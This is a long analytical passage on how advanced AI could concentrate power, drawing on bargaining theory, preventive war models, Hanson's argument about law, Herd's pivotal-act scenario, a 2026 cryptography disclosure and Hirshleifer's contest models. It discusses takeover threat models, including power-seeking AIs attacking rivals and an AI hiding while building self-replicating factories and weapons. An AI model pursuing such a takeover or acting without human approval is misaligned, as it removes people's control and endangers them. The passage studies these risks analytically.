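People who own little have often had power because those in charge needed them. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence keeps economies and states roughly in line with what people want. People steer both deliberately, by voting, boycotting and striking. They also do so without trying, because an economy that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive and able to work. In the United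 States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the most murderous governments in history relied on people, which limited how badly they could treat the population before they collapsed.

If machines do the work, a strike does an employer little harm. Carvalho points out that AI companies might gain the leverage that workers lose. Once a country's hospitals, banks and ministries run on a company's systems, the company could cut off access, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A few firms would control much of the world's cognitive labour, and unlike a factory owner, they could sell it anywhere from a single location.

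Military power has depended on population in a similar way. Carvalho recalls that after the Meiji restoration of 1868, conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could defeat the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who were the most skilled swordsmen in the world. The samurai soon lost their place in society. Drones and robot soldiers could displace conscripts in the same way. But Japan's new army still needed large numbers of Japanese people, whereas an automated army would need factories and electricity instead.

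A state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' wages has little incentive to ensure that those citizens are represented, as Kulveit and colleagues observe. Carvalho traces the welfare state to similar self-interest. Industrialization caused such upheaval that governments feared socialist revolution, and they introduced pensions, unemployment insurance, public education and healthcare to prevent it. If he is right, the rich and powerful would lose their selfish reason to pay for these programs just as large numbers of people came to depend on them, and would have no such reason to support a basic income either. Carvalho presents this as an extreme scenario, not a forecast, and it leaves out some protections. People would keep their votes, at least at first, and many of the powerful would sympathize with everyone else. But these protections would have to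 work without the self-interest that has supported them so far.

Even if ordinary people have AI too, unequal access to it could leave them at a disadvantage. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) study AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks for their owners. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run, and these differences compound one another. In studies they cite, a sophisticated corporate agent consistently exploited a weaker consumer agent to get a better deal. They think agents could also reduce inequality. Cheap ones could compare prices, spot deceptive practices and claim benefits on people's behalf. In some firms, AI tools have already raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but Sharp and colleagues doubt this effect will last once agents run whole workflows on their own.

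Even an excellent AI agent wouldn't restore Ben's leverage. It could negotiate a larger share of whatever his cooperation is worth to Ada, but it wouldn't make his cooperation worth more. If Ada can run a copy of the same agent at the same cost, she doesn't need Ben for access to it either.

This route to domination requires no war and no decision to seize power. A company automates because its competitors do, and a government taxes profits because that is where the money is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist such pressures lose out to those who don't. At the start, the small country from the first section could answer a threat from the leading company by banning the company's products, and the company would lose customers and skilled staff it needed. Ten years later, the company's systems run the country's grid and hospitals, and the country makes nothing the company wants.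 The company can now interfere with the country at will, though nobody has attacked the country or broken a promise to it.

This could happen even if no actor pulled ahead of its rivals. The two states and three companies could remain evenly matched, each safe from the other four, while everyone else lost all leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that power will pass to the AI systems themselves, but people would lose the same leverage if every system obeyed its owner perfectly.

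### A law that the strong need for themselves

The most promising reply, made by the economist Robin Hanson in *Prefer Law to Values*, accepts that the weak may become useless to the strong. When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak, stupid ones that would stay low in status. Hanson thinks this is a mistake. Someone forced to move abroad would look for a country where their skills were in demand and the law kept theft and violence in check. They wouldn't look for short, sickly people or study surveys of the locals' values. A retiree choosing a country would care less about the demand for their skills, but just as much about the law.

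Hanson expects people to be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than humans. How people fare then depends on whether the robots respect property, and he is optimistic if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. That world would be so rich that even a modest income should buy people a comfortable place in it, if not a central one. Hanson is writing about robots with their own values, but his argument applies equally to companies and states whose machines obey them. The five actors need enforceable contracts and secure property to deal with each other. If a small country's property rests on the same rules, an attack on it would weaken rules that the five rely on.

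Hanson doesn't explain why the strong would keep applying the law to people they could safely rob. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate, and the group has two reasons to stay together that don't depend on kindness. First, breaking away is dangerous, because a would-be looter has to recruit a majority before anybody reports the plot, and every new recruit makes discovery more likely. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, everybody expects it to happen again, and members of the majority fear that they could be among the next victims.

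A worked example shows how strongly this fear can deter the strong from robbing the weak. Ten equally strong actors hold 50 each, and the weak hold 10 in total. If the ten rob the weak, each gains 1. Suppose this leads to a second round, in which nine of them turn on the tenth, half of its 50 is destroyed and the nine share the rest. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, each actor has a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 90 per cent chance of gaining about 2.8, which is an expected loss of 2.5. Robbing the weak is therefore profitable only if the chance of a second round is below 40 per cent. If the weak hold 1 in total instead of 10, that chance must be below 4 per cent. This supports Hanson's picture of a comfortable retirement, because the less the weak have that the strong want, the less reason the strong have to put the law at risk. The result also depends on fighting destroying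 wealth. If the nine could take all 50 intact, each actor's expected loss from a second round would be zero, and the fear would not deter anyone willing to gamble.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the objection that the strong could agree to exclude the weak and keep the law for each other. If a clear line separates the strong from the weak, each of the strong can expect the others to take its side, so it is no longer dangerous to break ranks first. The line also makes the robbery look like a special case. When no similar line divides the strong from each other, they need not expect a second round of robbery, and in the example the chance of one drops towards zero. The post therefore recommends blurring the line through trade and friendship across it and a wide variety of robots and robot-human mixtures. It also warns against giving the two sides separate laws.

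History supports the objection. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Charles Mills argues that white people have had a real, though often unspoken, agreement to enforce white supremacy, following rules among themselves while dominating and exploiting everyone else. A follower of Gauthier can answer that such an agreement is irrational, because both sides could have gained from cooperating. That answer doesn't help people whom automation has left with nothing to contribute. On the other side, *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers the impression that even criminals and hated minorities usually fare much better than they would with no law at all, but it admits that a majority can easily steal from a minority under the guise of justice.

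The five actors in the opening case would find exclusion easier than a large society would. Their leaders could meet in one room, so they would hardly need to recruit conspirators in secret, and the line between those who command the most capable AI and those who don't is very clear. But the five are also clearly divided into states and companies. If all five agreed to disregard the rights of everyone without advanced AI, the three companies would have to wonder whether the two states might next disregard the rights of companies. That gives the companies a selfish reason to defend the small country's property, which is stronger if the states' armies are more dangerous than the companies' systems.

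The protection Hanson describes also covers only what people own. It would help Ben with his field a great deal, but it would do very little for Ben the contract drafter, who could starve even if property law were perfectly enforced.

The law would give the small country some real freedom. None of the five could interfere with it at will, because the others would have reason to stop them. But this protection lasts only while no actor is stronger than all the rest combined. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that an actor that strong no longer needs to worry about the law.

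## Why a growing gap in power undermines promises and rewards striking first

An actor is unlikely to become stronger than all the others combined without warning. The others may notice its lead growing months beforehand, while they can still act. Even if they trust the leader's intentions today, they may wonder whether it will keep its promises once they can no longer punish it for breaking them.

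A rising actor might sincerely offer its rival an even split forever, but once it has grown stronger it will be able to demand more, and no court can hold it to the earlier deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A rival that foresees it may prefer to fight at once, while it still has a good chance of winning. In 1914, for example, some German commanders wanted war soon because they expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917. A preventive attack can happen even when both sides know exactly how strong each is and will become.

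The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where he traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. He also counts disputes over indivisible goods as commitment problems, because drawing lots for the good settles the dispute only if the loser accepts the result.

### When a declining actor fights

Suppose two actors share a benefit worth 1 in each period, such as a year's revenue from a market. Each period of delay multiplies its value to them by *d*. If *d* is 0.9 and the benefits continue forever, they are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − *d*) = 10 in total.

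The declining actor would win a war today with probability *p*. The winner would keep the whole flow forever, and the war would do damage worth *c* to the declining actor, whoever won. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to that actor.

If it waits, its chance of winning drops once, by *s*, before the next period. The most that the rising actor can give it in the current period is the whole flow, 1. After that, the rising actor only has to leave it as much as it could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. Because that comes a period later, waiting is worth at most 1 + *d*[(*p* − *s*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*]. Fighting is worth more than this when

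*ds*/(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *d*).

The left side is what the declining actor loses by growing weaker. The right side contains the two benefits of waiting: the rising actor can hand over the rest of the current flow, and the declining actor puts off the cost of war for a period.

With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, the right side is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

| Drop in the chance of winning (*s*) | Loss from growing weaker | Value of fighting now | Highest value of waiting | Result |
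|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.6 | War |

The war in the second row is wasteful for both sides. If it also costs the rising actor 1, the declining actor expects 5 from fighting and the rising actor expects 3, although they could have shared 10. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would give them 5.5 and 4.5. But after the shift in power, the rising actor could cut the declining actor's share to 40 per cent, and the declining actor would accept because fighting would then be worth no more than that. The declining actor can foresee this, so it doesn't believe a promise of 55 per cent.

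The speed of a shift in power matters more than its total size. If the declining actor's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in two steps of 0.05, the rising actor can keep the peace by handing over 95 per cent of the flow in the first period and 90 per cent in the second. Tripling the cost of war to 3 raises the largest single-step drop that the declining actor will tolerate only from about 0.056 to 0.078, because a costlier war also weakens its position in all later bargaining. Patience makes war more likely. In this example, an actor that valued the next period half as much as the present one would never fight, but one that cared a great deal about the distant future would fight over a small drop.

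The condition assumes that the rising actor will later take everything it can. If the two actors would instead split the savings from avoiding war evenly, the declining actor would tolerate a drop of up to about 0.156, and both rows of the table would end in peace. A reputation for moderate bargaining could therefore prevent a war, but an actor that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has little reason to protect that reputation.

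A declining actor is also most likely to attack while it is still strong. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would fight to prevent a drop in that chance of little more than 2 percentage points. Below 20 per cent, it would never fight, since even a single period's flow of benefits is worth more to it than a war. In the opening case, the two states and the other companies would have the strongest motive for a preventive attack early on, when the company's lead was still modest but growing fast. Instead of starting a conventional war, they could sabotage the company's data centres, an option that some writers want states to hold in reserve as a deterrent. But each of the four would prefer the others to take the risk, which might delay an attack until it was too late to work.

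Predictions of preventive war can fail badly. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own, but it did not attack. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. In the model's terms, *p* was doubtful and *c* was very high. Many Americans also thought such an attack would be monstrous, and the model does not include moral objections.

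### Concessions and surprise

A rising actor could try to reassure its rivals by giving something up, but concessions can shift power too. Fearon's example is the Soviet Union's demand in 1939 for a few islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland's leaders refused because they feared that the islands would put the Soviet Union in a better position to demand more, and the two countries were soon at war. Conceding AI chips could cause the same problem. A company that gives a stronger rival some of its chips to avoid a fight also helps that rival train systems it could use in the next dispute.

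Even equals can fail to reach a deal if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Take the evenly matched rivals from the earlier bargaining example, who would each lose 0.1 by fighting. If whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a surprise attack. No division of the prize gives both 0.55. In general, no peaceful deal satisfies both sides when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here it raises that chance by 0.3, from 35 to 65 per cent, while the combined losses are 0.2.

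Obedient AI does little to make promises more credible, because an owner who orders its systems to respect a treaty can later reverse the order. A system that refused the reversal could bind its owner, but it would not be fully obedient. The owner would have to want this restriction before becoming strong, and its rivals would have to be able to check that the restriction was real.

### The leader's calculation

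The leader must also decide whether to strike first. It may expect its rivals to catch up or attack, and an early strike could prevent either. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this decision in a draft about whether a world with superintelligence will end up with one dominant system or several. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model compares three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an unprepared rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare to stop that attack. Lag is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's.

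The leader starts planning when its AI becomes capable enough. The rival reaches the same point later and only then begins its defence. One actor therefore prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The model assumes that the time an AI needs to become capable of attack or defence is the same for both, so this time does not affect the outcome. Because the rival starts late, it can lose even if defending is much quicker than attacking.

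Nobody knows these times in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore model each one as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation, and calculate the chance that the leader is fast enough. The averages in their two examples could be in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one actor prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 1 |
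| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

In the upper row, the leader attacks on about day 6, and the rival isn't ready until about day 63. In the lower row, the rival is ready on about day 18, twelve days before the leader can attack. Under this model, a two-month lead could therefore be decisive in one world while a two-week lead is useless in another.

Which row is closer to reality depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on computer security research. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. If the defender can find and repair nearly all of its flaws, the attack will probably fail. Cheap AI labour could move the world from the first situation towards the second, but defenders would need time to finish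 the repairs.

A leader that could win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 5. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to 0, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and at −30 it rises to 90 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the same general conclusion without assigning numbers. In their analysis, leaders almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and laggards almost always defend.

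Several rivals are harder to defeat than one, because the leader must divide its resources and be fast enough against each of them. If the company in the opening case had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of its four rivals, and the four results were independent, its chance of defeating all of them would be about 72 per cent. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because a method that worked against one company's network might work against the others.

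Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks in the model. An actor that might be the laggard has to worry that its rival will strike while it is still preparing, so it puts more effort into defence. This seems to contradict Fearon, who considers uncertainty about strength a cause of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain the difference by noting that actors in their model can't bargain. Openness helps actors find a deal when they can make reliable ones, but when they can't, the leader may learn from it that attacking is safe.

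Leaving out bargaining is a strong assumption, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend by citing the commitment problem. A laggard that pays the leader to hold back gains no lasting protection, because the leader can still attack afterwards. If the payment strengthens the leader, it also makes an attack more likely to succeed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for exceptions where the leader has much to gain from trade or where designers have given AI systems a basic drive to keep their promises.

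### When people give the orders

The actors in the model are power-seeking AIs that have their own goals, want to improve themselves and regard rivals as obstacles. If an AI is obedient, the motive to attack has to come from its owner. Some owners would have that motive, but a company's directors may care more about profits and avoiding prison than about removing every possible rival, and most people would not want to order an attack that killed many people.

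Failure would also be worse for people than for an AI program, which can leave copies of itself on other computers. A president or a chief executive has only one body and usually a family. If an attack on a nuclear-armed state failed, that state could retaliate by destroying the attacker's cities. In the numerical example, human command therefore lowers the value of failure and may also raise the value of peace.

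People are also slow to make decisions. Suppose a government with the advantages in the upper row of the table spends ten weeks arguing about whether to attack. Its attack time rises from 6 days to 76, while a rival that has been preparing is safe by about day 63. The delay removes almost all of the leader's advantage. But if the rival's government takes equally long to approve its defences, the leader still wins. Officials may respond by letting their AI systems act without approval, which would make both sides faster and give people less control over what happens.

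States also have armies, nuclear weapons and allies before they have advanced AI, so parts of their defence may be ready before the leader begins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a conflict between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war than like the cyberattacks that inspired their model, so the model would fit it poorly. The same doubt applies to a war between two states that use AI. The model fits best when the target is a computer system, for example when one company tries to disable another company's AI.

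### Herd's contest with many players

Seth Herd expects a disaster even if people stay in command of AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues that developers will probably build AI that takes orders, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because such an AI is easier to correct. The first group to have one could try to stop anyone else from building another, which Herd and others call a pivotal act. If progress is fairly slow, this will be difficult, because the group would have to break into rival projects and then monitor the whole world. The attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and the group's leaders might not dare to try.

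So the technology spreads until somebody orders a takeover. Herd imagines the AI hiding while it builds self-replicating factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and develops weapons there until it has one good enough to win. In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, secrecy lengthens the lag because other actors don't know they need to catch up.

One commenter found a tension in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and stay on top, it has carried out a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be as hard as Herd assumes. If they are that hard, the attacker can't prevent new rivals from appearing, and attacking first doesn't secure a lasting victory. Someone replied in the same discussion that a pivotal act can be possible but very bloody, so decent leaders might put it off until it became bloodier still, or until the worst person with the technology did it instead.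 This answers the charge of contradiction, but it weakens the claim that the first attacker probably wins, because an attack can be disastrous for everyone without giving the attacker lasting control.

Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology, where a pathogen may be much easier to release than to stop. Herd's post cites Eli Tyre's argument that an aggressor can choose the kind of attack that is cheapest, quietest and hardest to stop, so good defences in most areas don't help if one area is left open. An advantage in biology alone might therefore be enough. But an aggressor that wanted to rule afterwards would still have to protect itself and its supporters from its own pathogen, which is much harder than releasing it.

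Readers also disagreed about the effect of having more players. One suggested that it could strengthen deterrence, since an aggressor would face an alliance of everyone else. Herd treats the growing number of players as a danger. Adding players can strengthen deterrence and also raise the risk that someone attacks. If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack, the yearly chance of at least one attack order is about 5 per cent with five actors and 63 per cent with a hundred. A hundred actors might be much harder to conquer than five, but even a failed attack with advanced weapons could kill a great many people.

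Herd's post predicted a contest among many actors. Two days later, he added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that he thought the first groups with such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act to prevent this before it spread, even at high risk. He hopes that they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. Later they would use their AI to work out how to build one that serves everybody's values, and hand power over to it.

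The plan also has a commitment problem. While the moratorium lasted, everyone else would depend on the leading group's promise to share the benefits and eventually give up its power. States that doubted the promise would have a reason to attack before the moratorium took effect.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

One of Herd's readers expected AI companies not to block each other at all, because doing so would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business. Events in late 2026 were a limited test of how companies behave when they have a secret advantage. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company that secretly exploited such a weakness might be able to read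 its rivals' messages or impersonate their servers.

Both companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to make public. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and began moving their own systems to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. Neither is known to have used the weaknesses against anyone. Their restraint is evidence against the idea that whoever first obtains an offensive capability will rush to use it, but the strength of that evidence depends on why they held back.

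Law explains part of it. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in the United States, and the government is far stronger than either company. The companies were in the same position as the lawful paperclip-making AI in Barnett's example, which trades because the police could shut it down. The law has less to do with their decision to report the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the White House Accord that leading AI companies had signed in September. That accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as inviting the companies to police themselves.

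The government can apply pressure without a law. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency. The sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. The agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

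The companies also had reputations to protect. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how both were preparing in September to sell shares to the public and trying to persuade governments that their models were safe. Customers who trust an AI company with their data would probably leave if they learned that it was breaking encryption for its own benefit. Each company depends on the same cryptography as everyone else, so publishing the methods could also have exposed its own systems.

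Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. The attacks put no system in use at risk. The company therefore seems to have kept only the more dangerous work secret, as a firm that cared about its reputation or the public would.

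The companies may also have had little to gain from an attack. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings break any standard or merely weaken the assumptions behind it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted US agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026), collected more alarming accounts. One cryptographer infers that the secret finding may be an attack on widely used elliptic curves, and another has heard from a source that one such curve is "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. If exploiting the weakness would take an impractical amount of computing, the companies gave up very little by not trying. Because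 two companies found weaknesses separately, neither could count on being the only one with such a finding for long.

Intelligence agencies have different incentives. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Even a slow attack on old messages could be valuable to a state. By reporting their findings, the companies may have given a possible weapon to an agency whose work includes breaking codes. The agency responded by urging the owners of sensitive American systems to replace the vulnerable cryptography quickly, which protects those systems however it uses the findings. Soghoian adds that only people with access to classified information can know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses.

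So the case is good evidence that companies can restrain themselves under a much stronger government, but weak evidence about what governments will do to each other. The reported pause shows why governments might find restraint harder. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept working on cryptography during those two months, most of the American lead in that field could be gone. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. An American official who agreed with him would have a reason to end the pause, even if the official thought a worldwide pause would make everyone safer.

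## Whether contests for power even out or end with one winner

Losing two months would matter little if rivals tend to catch up, but a great deal if small leads tend to grow. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) worked out when a balance between rivals can last. By anarchy he means that participants can seize and defend resources, with no higher authority making the rules. His examples include international struggles for resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and miners defending their claims in the California gold rush. Each participant divides its resources between production and fighting, and the result can be stable rather than chaotic, though it breaks down easily.

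### How much extra effort is worth

In Hirshleifer's model, one side's odds of beating another equal the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to the power *m*. This exponent is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small advantage in effort changes the odds. If *m* is 2 and one side puts in twice as much effort as the other, its odds are 2² to 1, or 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance of winning.

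| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with twice the effort | Chance of winning with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 94% | 99.99% |

Decisiveness matters even more when the prize is something the sides will use in the next contest, such as land, factories or AI chips. Suppose both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and after each round they hold resources in proportion to their chances of winning it. One side starts with twice as much as the other. If *m* is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 1.41 to 1 after one round, 1.19 to 1 after two and 1.09 to 1 after three. If *m* is 1, the advantage stays at 2 to 1. If *m* is 2, it grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

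A lasting balance therefore needs strongly diminishing returns to fighting, so that doubling the effort much less than doubles the odds. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2010) points out that Hirshleifer assumes a decisiveness below 1 in his contests between two sides. His other condition is that every side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. A side that spends too much on fighting can fall below that minimum even if it never loses a battle.

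When either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy with somebody in charge, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources. Fish in the open sea, for example, don't defend territories, because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. Trained AI models could become a resource of this kind. A model is a set of files, and if spies could copy any new model within weeks, its owner would gain little by guarding it. Data centres and power stations are much easier to hold.

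### The paradox of power

Poorer sides often do better in conflicts than their resources would suggest. Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) attributes this to their stronger incentive to fight. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* sets out the simplest version of the model. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which they split in proportion to their fighting efforts (a decisiveness of 1).

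Suppose one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. In equilibrium, each puts 25 into fighting. The richer side produces 35 and the poorer side 15, so the shared pot holds 50. Each side takes 25, and the richer side's original advantage disappears. It could fight harder, but only by producing less, and it already contributes most of the pot. Fighting has also used up half of what the two sides could have produced together.

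The two sides' incomes stay equal until one has more than three times the resources of the other. Beyond that point, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still ends up with less, though the gap in income is smaller than the original gap in resources. Hirshleifer's examples of the paradox include the Vietnam War and the poor nomads who preyed on rich cities and empires.

High decisiveness can reverse the result. The table applies the same model to a side with 90 and a side with 10.

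| Decisiveness (*m*) | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Ratio (9 to 1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 32 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 47 | 22 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 11 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 66 | 5 | 14 to 1 |

At a decisiveness of 2, the poorer side still gains on the richer side in this model, whereas in the earlier example the stronger side ended up with everything. This is because both sides here keep their original resources and fight only over what they produce, so a loser can fight just as hard next time. The model fits a company that loses customers to a rival, but not one that loses its data centres.

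The poorer side may also prefer not to fight. Caruso describes a model by the economist Stergios Skaperdas in which peace is possible if weapons are not very effective and a side without weapons still keeps some share of the output. In one equilibrium, only the less productive side arms, since it gives up less by making weapons, and it ends up with more power. Skaperdas concludes that "cooperation itself can be consistent with domination of one party over another".

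### What AI does to the contest

Human armies run into diminishing returns as they grow because commanders have to recruit, train, feed and coordinate more people. An actor with twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of the same AI. This could make a lead in resources more decisive, although many copies working on one problem will eventually duplicate each other's work.

AI could also weaken the paradox of power by giving the poorer side too little time to catch up. That side catches up by moving people and factories from production into fighting, which takes months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A war that short would leave the poorer side no time to convert its economy. Conversion would be much quicker if the same AI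 systems could switch from designing products to attacking networks within a day, but the richer side could convert just as quickly.

The formulas leave out another weakness of the paradox. Rich countries have sometimes abandoned distant wars because voters would not accept more deaths for a cause that mattered little to them. A country that fought with machines would lose money instead of soldiers, and might keep fighting longer.

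The effectiveness of defence relative to attack is separate from decisiveness. Suppose an attacker puts in twice as much effort as a defender, but each unit of defence is worth three units of attack. The attacker's effective effort is then two-thirds of the defender's, so it wins 40 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and only about 16 per cent if decisiveness is 4. If each unit of attack is instead worth three units of defence, the attacker wins 86 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 99.9 per cent at 4. High decisiveness can therefore protect a weak actor when defence is more effective than attack. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, adds the balance between attack and defence to a model of Fearon's to study how it affects the welfare of states at peace and at war.

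AI may shift the balance towards attackers in some fields and defenders in others. It can repair software quickly, but physical defences take longer to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A weapon that AI could design mostly by simulation might therefore appear years before a defence that needed clinical trials or new buildings.

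Even if AI strengthened every side equally, contests might become more one-sided. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula, 200 drones against 100 have the same odds as 20 against 10. In another formula he proposed, the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts. If that formula gives 20 drones a 73 per cent chance of beating 10, it gives 200 drones a more than 99.99 per cent chance of beating 100. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses the difference version and finds four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. In that model, better weapons often drive conflict and less often resolve it. Which formula suits AI is an open question. If the difference formula does, automated factories that multiplied everybody's weapons by ten could turn a tolerable imbalance into a decisive one.

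### Leads that compound

One actor can also pull ahead by growing faster. Suppose two actors start at the same size, and one grows by 100 per cent a year and the other by 50 per cent. After five years the first is 32 times its original size and the second about 7.6 times, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. After ten years the ratio is nearly 18 to 1. If they fought after five years, each using the same fraction of its resources, the larger would have an 81 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and 95 per cent at 2.

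A lead in time doesn't compound in this way unless growth speeds up. If both actors double in size every year and one is six months ahead, it remains about 1.4 times as large as the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that developers were increasing their effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after the main training run, the increase was more than thirtyfold. At those rates, the 90-day gap between American and Chinese models that one of the Reuters sources mentioned would amount to a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 in effective compute. If AI helped developers make two years' worth of progress in each year, the same 90 days would amount to a factor of about 3.1 to 5.4. These figures measure AI development rather than military strength, but they show how a rival could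 stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in power.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores the possibility that growth might also accelerate with size. Today a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. If AI and robots could do all human work, it could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce still more output. A larger economy might then grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. For example, if growth rates rose in proportion to size, an economy of 100 that started out growing at 5 per cent a year would pull further ahead of an economy of 80 that started at 4 per cent.

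| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2 to 1 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 333 | 6 to 1 |

If both had kept growing at 5 per cent, the ratio would have stayed at 1.25 to 1. The formula can't hold forever, because it makes the larger economy infinite in year 20. Real growth would reach limits of land, energy or materials well before then. It would matter a great deal to people in the smaller economy whether this happened before or after their economy became irrelevant.

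Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. A country that gained this much while its rival kept growing at 2 per cent would take about nineteen years to double its size relative to the rival. That would give the rival plenty of time to adopt the same technology.

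### Outgrowing the rest of the world

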